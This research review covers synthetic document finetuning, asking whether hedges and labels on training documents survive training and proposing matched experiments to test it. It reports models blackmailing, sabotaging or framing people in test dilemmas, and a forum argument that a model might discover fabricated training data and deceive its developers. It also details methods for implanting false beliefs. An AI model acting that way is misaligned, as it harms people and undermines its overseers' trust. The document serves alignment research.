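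OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested part of the same dataset on a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and chat training. One document outlines a film, "The Watcher Within", about an AI monitor that chooses honesty over deception. When the models had to carry out tasks, the trained versions were indistinguishable from the baseline, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on every test unlike the training data. Tice and colleagues also report that their documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Even if a developer gets the labels right, training on the documents may not change the behaviour that matters most.

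### Documents that teach a model its principles

Anthropic has used synthetic documents on models it releases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that live up to it. They then placed the models in invented dilemmas where they could commit blackmail or sabotage, or frame someone. Training on a large set of constitution documents combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

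The researchers called the stories "clearly fictional", and most had nothing to do with blackmail. The stories were meant to make the model behave like the character, even though the events were invented. This would have failed if the fictional label had made the model disregard the whole story. Kutasov and colleagues measured the models' conduct but did not compare labelled stories with unlabelled ones, or check whether the models took the events as real.

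The experiment varied the epistemic status of claims about Claude. Some documents presented a trait as a wish ("Anthropic wants Claude to be like X"), others as an observation (Claude tends to be like X in practice), and others as a preference (Claude prefers to do X). But the experiment mainly compared documents with chats, and documents taught the facts better in every framing. It did not test whether a model trained on the wish could still distinguish it from the observation.

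One attribution partly survived training, though the developers did not want it to. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that a model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Their instructions for writing documents rely very little on labels. The prompt forbids any example of Claude or another real AI model violating the constitution, even with a comment that the behaviour was wrong, because the trained model could learn that this is how it behaves. This is a sensible precaution, given how little disclaimers have achieved. The prompt also instructs the writing model to avoid invented experts and detailed claims about the outside world, so there are fewer false claims for a label to correct.

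The same study suggests why an explanation may work where a label fails. Misalignment fell from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave, and to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about ethics. The transcripts were chats rather than documents with qualifiers, but the result fits the idea that models learn a conclusion more reliably when the training text states it explicitly.

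Li and colleagues published a related study in 2026 on training with a model specification, the same kind of document as the constitution. According to Jose and Stastny, Li and colleagues also used SDF to influence what models learn from later training, but did not try to break an existing association.

### The dispute over labelling

A developer could openly label synthetic documents, for example with a note that a language model wrote them to show how a good AI behaves. The 2026 forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argued that passing them off as ordinary text is dangerous. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in these documents. A capable model could work out that its developers had made up some of what it learned about the world.

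The post compares such a model to a child who rebels after discovering that their parents hid the outside world from them. Stories with this plot are common in training data, so a model might adopt the same role, distrust its developers and deceive them. The author calls this argument speculative and would prefer honest training data, such as Claude's constitution, which tries to shape the model's principles without changing its beliefs about the world.

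Two commenters doubted that a model would rebel over these documents, but both favoured telling models what the documents are for. One pointed out that there is no experimental evidence of such a rebellion, and argued that a model with a good starting character is less likely to resent its training. This commenter saw "no reason to lie to the model at all", because a developer can state what the stories are for without making them less effective. The other argued that to resent the documents, a model would need to understand its own situation during pretraining, or recall individual documents in detail much later. By then it would have seen many kinds of synthetic text and would have no reason to resent these documents in particular.

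Both sides favour openness, but they disagree about whether unlabelled documents do harm. The best argument against labels comes from outside their exchange. An experimenter who needs a model to believe something false has an obvious reason not to say that it is false, and even a developer with honest aims might worry that a label would teach the model to discount the text. The Pythia experiments show that this can happen when a tag reliably predicts which text is useful.

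The evidence on disclaimers suggests that labeling documents as synthetic would do little to reduce the effectiveness of synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Models learned plausible claims even from documents openly described as synthetic, which is more relevant here than the finding the first commenter cited, that credible names made no clear difference to SDF. The same result weakens the case that labels make training honest. If a model learns the content but not the label, it has not learned where the text came from, even though the developer disclosed it.

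The post's author replied that these experiments were much smaller. Tice and colleagues used about 11 billion synthetic tokens, roughly 550 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. Nobody seems to have compared labelled and unlabelled documents at that scale.

### Side effects on the sense of reality

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist can make a model readier to accept other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by putting their real-or-fictional question to the finetuned models as well, for 24 invented names and 24 real things of the same kinds. From a model's probabilities for the two words, they calculated

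p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

Their score, reality separation, is the average p for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A score of 1 means the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means it can't tell them apart at all.

| Model | p for real things | p for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
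| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The entire loss of separation came from the models treating invented things as real, not from rejecting real ones, even though each of the 25 models had trained on only one false fact. Separation fell less for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts and Narnia, from 0.992 to 0.925 after ordinary SDF. Prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage, but the tag may not be the reason, because the method differs from ordinary SDF in several ways, including the ordinary chats in its training data.

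This side effect can look like the loss of a qualifier. If a model trained on labelled stories about an invented dentist later describes the dentist as real, it may have lost the label, or it may have become more likely to call any unfamiliar name real.

Researchers noticed something similar with facts in a study where they trained Qwen3-32B on documents about its own mistaken beliefs. After SDF on one new fact, the model became more confident about other facts it had not been trained on, but no more accurate. Another language model graded both confidence and accuracy. This is a problem for developers who want hedges to survive, because the training may raise the model's confidence regardless of how the documents are worded.

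Reports of damage to general ability vary. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three standard tests. Tice and colleagues found an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests. Apollo's team saw some decline on tests of knowledge and instruction following. Between 2% and 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b also trailed off into random text, apparently because the model was losing the ability to end a reply. This almost never happened with Kimi K2.5.

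Models can also learn unintended facts from the documents. At one point Apollo's synthetic data contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. The team reduced such repetition by listing names and phrases to avoid and by putting randomly generated names in the writing prompts.

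## How to write qualified documents and test them

No published experiment has tested a complete method for writing documents whose qualifiers survive finetuning, but existing results support parts of one. In the procedure below, "tested" means researchers trained models with and without the step and compared them. "Inferred" means related results suggest the step helps, and "untested" means only argument supports it.

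1. Write down the intended status of each claim before generating any text (untested).
2. Put that status into every sentence that carries the claim (inferred).
3. Vary the wording and the type of document (tested for asserted claims, inferred for qualified ones).
4. Compare each machine revision with its draft, and reject it if the claim has become more or less certain (untested).
5. Give the claim the same status in every document (tested for asserted claims, inferred for qualified ones).

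### The cake paragraph, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn that baking cakes at 450°F is an unconfirmed idea from one small trial. A first draft might rely on a disclaimer:

> The claims in this article are unconfirmed. Cakes bake best at 450°F. The high heat sets the crust early and shortens the baking time. Home bakers should preheat their ovens to 450°F.

In step 1, the developer records the claim's status (uncertain), the reason for it (one small trial that nobody has repeated) and the accepted alternative (350°F). The developer also writes the answer the trained model should give: "350°F is standard. One small trial suggests that 450°F may work, but nobody has repeated it." To write this answer, the developer has to decide what "uncertain" should mean in practice, and the judge can later score the model's answers against the written one.

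In step 2, the status moves into the sentences:

> One small trial suggests that cakes may bake well at 450°F. If the result holds up, the high heat might set the crust early and shorten the baking time. Nobody has repeated the trial, so home bakers should keep using 350°F.

The supporting details now have hedges too. Each hedge comes before the words it qualifies, so it is in context when the model predicts them, and the last sentence states the conclusion a reader should draw. The best evidence for this step comes from the documents denying that Claude reward hacks and from the experiment in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona*, where the documents attributed a false claim to Qwen3 and denied the claim. Both sets of models learned at least part of the intended status. Neither experiment compared its documents with a version that put the status in a disclaimer, so it is only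 an inference that this step helps.

Step 3 produces other versions of the same content, such as this one for a newspaper column:

> A hotter oven might make a better sponge. A baking school tried 450°F on a few cakes and liked the results, but it hasn't repeated the trial. For now, 350°F remains the standard.

Slocum and colleagues tested variety by changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. As in their comparison with paraphrases, variety helped mainly on questions that required the model to use the claim. They also found that documents with a setting and a format, such as news articles, worked better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens.

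To get variety, Sutradhar and Roger combined 18 document types with six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, and three lengths between 110 and 520 words. In their recipe, some documents assume the fact as background or mention it in passing, and a sentence such as "Because cakes bake at 450°F, ovens wear out quickly" has no hedge. For qualified claims, the recipe needs to be changed so that these mentions include the qualifier, as the main statement does.

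In step 4, a model revises the draft from step 2 and might return this:

> A recent trial shows that cakes bake well at 450°F. The high heat sets the crust early and shortens the baking time. More research would help, but home bakers can already try it.

The developer should reject this revision because it changes "suggests" to "shows" and drops the other hedges on the claim. To avoid some of these losses, the developer should remove the standard editing instruction to delete hedging. One round of revision is enough, since when Slocum and colleagues tried a second round on asserted claims, belief stayed the same or fell slightly. Belem and colleagues found that setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most probable next token, increased certainty distortion.

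They also found that comparing a draft directly with its revision works better than scoring each text separately. Older classifiers that rated one text at a time gave almost everything a high certainty score and missed the changes. A judge model should therefore see both texts, unlabelled and in both orders. For a large set of documents, the developer can first check a random sample. If 10% of revisions change the certainty, a sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Belem and colleagues suggest rejecting rewrites that fail such a comparison but did not test doing so, and nobody has tested whether it changes what a model learns from the documents.

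Step 5 applies to the whole set. An oven manual written from the same universe context might contain the line "For cakes, select 450°F", which would contradict the newspaper column. The corrected version could read:

> The cake setting is 350°F. Some bakers are trying 450°F, but its benefits are unconfirmed.

The evidence that consistency helps comes from asserted claims. Slocum and colleagues substantially raised belief in such claims by making poor documents agree with the universe context. If qualified claims work the same way, a hedge in the universe context should help only if the documents agree with it. The developer can catch many problems by reading about five documents before generating thousands.

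### A matched test

A fair test trains models on the same claims under each phrasing and changes as little else as possible. It needs these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Documents that assert the claim | Shows whether the training can implant the claim at all |
| The same documents with the qualifier in each sentence that carries the claim | Measures the effect of the phrasing |
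| The asserting documents under a disclaimer | Shows whether qualified sentences do better than a label |
| The untrained model | Shows what the model already says |
| The untrained model with some of the documents in its prompt | Shows whether it understands the qualifier when it can read it |

The versions should be equally long and mention the claim equally often, because repetition alone can strengthen a belief. Only the hedged cake paragraph mentions 350°F, so the asserted one could add that many recipes still recommend that temperature.

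Belem and colleagues used a method that would suit this. To check their measure of certainty, they had two models edit scientific findings so that only the wording about certainty changed. Most edits affected only a few words. They then checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and three of them labelled 150 pairs by hand.

Such small edits isolate the effect of the wording but don't produce the best possible qualified document. A document written as a denial from the start would have different supporting details, such as burnt sponges and a misprinted recipe. Testing both kinds of document would separate the effect of the qualifier from the effect of writing the whole document around it.

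The prompt condition helps locate the cause of a failure. If the model ignores the qualifier even with the documents in its prompt, the wording may be unclear. If it respects the qualifier there but not after training, training is the problem, and the developer may need a method that alters the gradient, such as Penman's. A prompt can also test the measure of belief. Wang and colleagues compared SDF with putting the false fact in an untrained model's system prompt. According to *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, the prompt should not make the model believe the fact, so a measure that reports belief is giving a false positive.

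Most of the claims should be ones the model could not have learned before finetuning, such as events after its knowledge cutoff or the invented events in the dataset from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Using claims from more than one source also helps. Before reinforcement learning, two of the models Sutradhar and Roger trained believed about 78% of new facts from the researchers' own collection without citing the prompt, but only about 55% of facts from two public datasets.

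Testing 24 claims in six phrasings would take 144 training runs with one claim per model, but only six if each model is trained on all 24 claims. Each model's training data would include four claims in each phrasing, and the phrasings would rotate across models so that each claim appears once in every form. This is feasible, since Slocum and colleagues put 40 facts into one 8-billion-parameter model for their probing experiments. Training on many denials might make a model less likely to accept the other claims, and a few single-claim runs would help to check for that. Both designs need 144 sets of documents, which would cost about $11,500 at roughly $80 per set of 40,000 documents, or a quarter of that with 10,000 per set.

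### A result that depended on one claim

An informal experiment from 2026 shows why the matching matters. Its author finetuned a model on false documents with different framings of roughly equal length. Plainly stating that the document was false had little effect. Belief fell significantly when the framing attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call the claim false. The author's explanation was that the framings that worked resembled text the model had already seen in training.

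A commenter objected that a test with a single claim can't show whether the model has learned to attend to denials or just to disbelieve that one claim. The author agreed, and attributed much of the effect to this and to differences in phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, seemed to make a large difference, perhaps because it identified what the denial was about. General denials were hard to get working reliably.

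Equal length was therefore not enough. A better test would vary the framing and the mention of the subject separately:

| | Subject not mentioned | Subject mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain denial | The document below is false. | The document below is false, including what it says about oven temperatures. |
| Expert denial | A leading food scientist says the document below is false. | A leading food scientist says the document below is false, including what it says about oven temperatures. |

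Belief should be lower in the second row than in the first if the expert matters, and lower in the right-hand column than in the left if naming the subject matters. The experimenter would repeat all four versions for many claims, adding neutral words to make the versions equal in length.

### Scoring the answers

The judge sorts each answer into one of four outcomes. These examples answer the question "What oven temperature should I use for a sponge cake?"

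| Outcome | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Claim asserted | Use 450°F. |
| Claim given with its qualifier | 350°F is standard, though one small trial suggests that 450°F may work. |
| Claim denied | Use 350°F. The advice to bake at 450°F is wrong. |
| Claim unknown | Use 350°F. |

The last answer counts as unknown because it shows no sign that the model learned anything from the documents. A follow-up question, such as whether anyone has recommended 450°F, can show whether it did. The correct outcome is the third if the documents deny the claim, and the second if they hedge it, attribute it, make it conditional or label it as fiction. The judge should also record which qualifier the model gave, since a model trained on "Marta says" that answers "possibly" has not kept the attribution.

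Existing judges need changes before they can do this. In Sutradhar and Roger's pushback test, the instructions tell the judge to ignore any labels the model attaches to its own statements, but here the test measures those labels. The judges that Slocum and colleagues used on indirect questions also differ in how they treat silence. On questions about a claim's consequences, they usually count an answer that doesn't mention the false claim as belief in the true world. On practical tasks, they count a doubtful case as ambiguous.

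The total used to calculate belief should include every answer, even those that count as unknown. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, the finetuned models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. The researchers calculated belief only from the remaining answers. If each model asserted the claim in 80% of the answers it gave, both would score 80%, even though the finetuned model would assert the claim for 64% of all questions and the original for 40%. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this problem by dividing by all pairs of facts and questions. Incoherent answers should also stay in the total, with their number reported separately.

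One figure can then summarise how much of the claim got through without its qualifier:

leakage = (q − u) / (a − u),

where q is the share of answers that assert the claim after training on the qualified documents, a is the share after training on the asserting documents, and u is the untrained model's share. If these are 45%, 85% and 5%, the leakage is 0.5, so the qualifier prevented half of the increase. Leakage near zero is not proof that the qualifier survived, because the model may have learned nothing. The share of answers with the correct outcome shows whether it did.

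### Indirect questions, further training and unrelated facts

Direct questions can miss a lost qualifier. A model might recite that 450°F is unconfirmed and then write oven software that uses it as the default. The test should include tasks, questions about consequences, and requests for estimates, all worded so that they don't suggest an answer. In one of their example questions, Sutradhar and Roger ask for a number of years "based on this account", which invites the model to accept the account whether or not it believes it. Translating the questions is another easy check, though nobody seems to have tried it with a qualifier. Slocum and colleagues asked about implanted claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and found the same level of belief as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

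The experimenter should repeat the questions after further training. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller et al., 2024) found that the effects of training on facts that conflict with a model's knowledge can last a long time, but that a suitable form of later training can largely erase them. Either the qualifier or the claim it belongs to could fade first. Further training on ordinary conversations would show whether normal development removes the qualifier, and further training on a few documents that assert the claim would show how easily someone could overturn the qualifier. Models originally trained on documents that assert the claim need the same further training for comparison.

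Questions about unrelated facts test whether the model has learned to hedge or deny claims beyond those in the documents. A model trained on thousands of hedged sentences might start to hedge the boiling point of water, but it would still look successful if tested only on the hedged claims. A model trained on denials might reject true statements about baking. The questions should cover well-known truths, well-known falsehoods and invented names that appear in none of the documents.

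### How many claims to test

Some claims are much easier to implant than others, so a result from a few claims may say little about the next one. If the scores for different claims have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average over n claims is

SE = s / √n.

Suppose the standard deviation of belief rates across claims is 0.25. With 6 claims, the standard error is about 0.10, so a measured belief rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 86%. With 24 claims, the standard error is about 0.05 and the interval is about 49% to 71%. Asking a thousand questions about one claim would measure that claim precisely but wouldn't narrow either interval.

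Testing the same claims under every phrasing makes the comparison more precise, because a claim that is easy to implant tends to score highly under all of them. The experimenter should calculate the difference in score between two phrasings for each claim and average the differences. If scores have a standard deviation of s across claims under each phrasing, and a correlation of r between the two phrasings, the standard deviation of the differences is s·√(2(1 − r)). With s = 0.25, r = 0.75 and 24 claims, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.04, compared with 0.07 if each phrasing had its own 24 claims.
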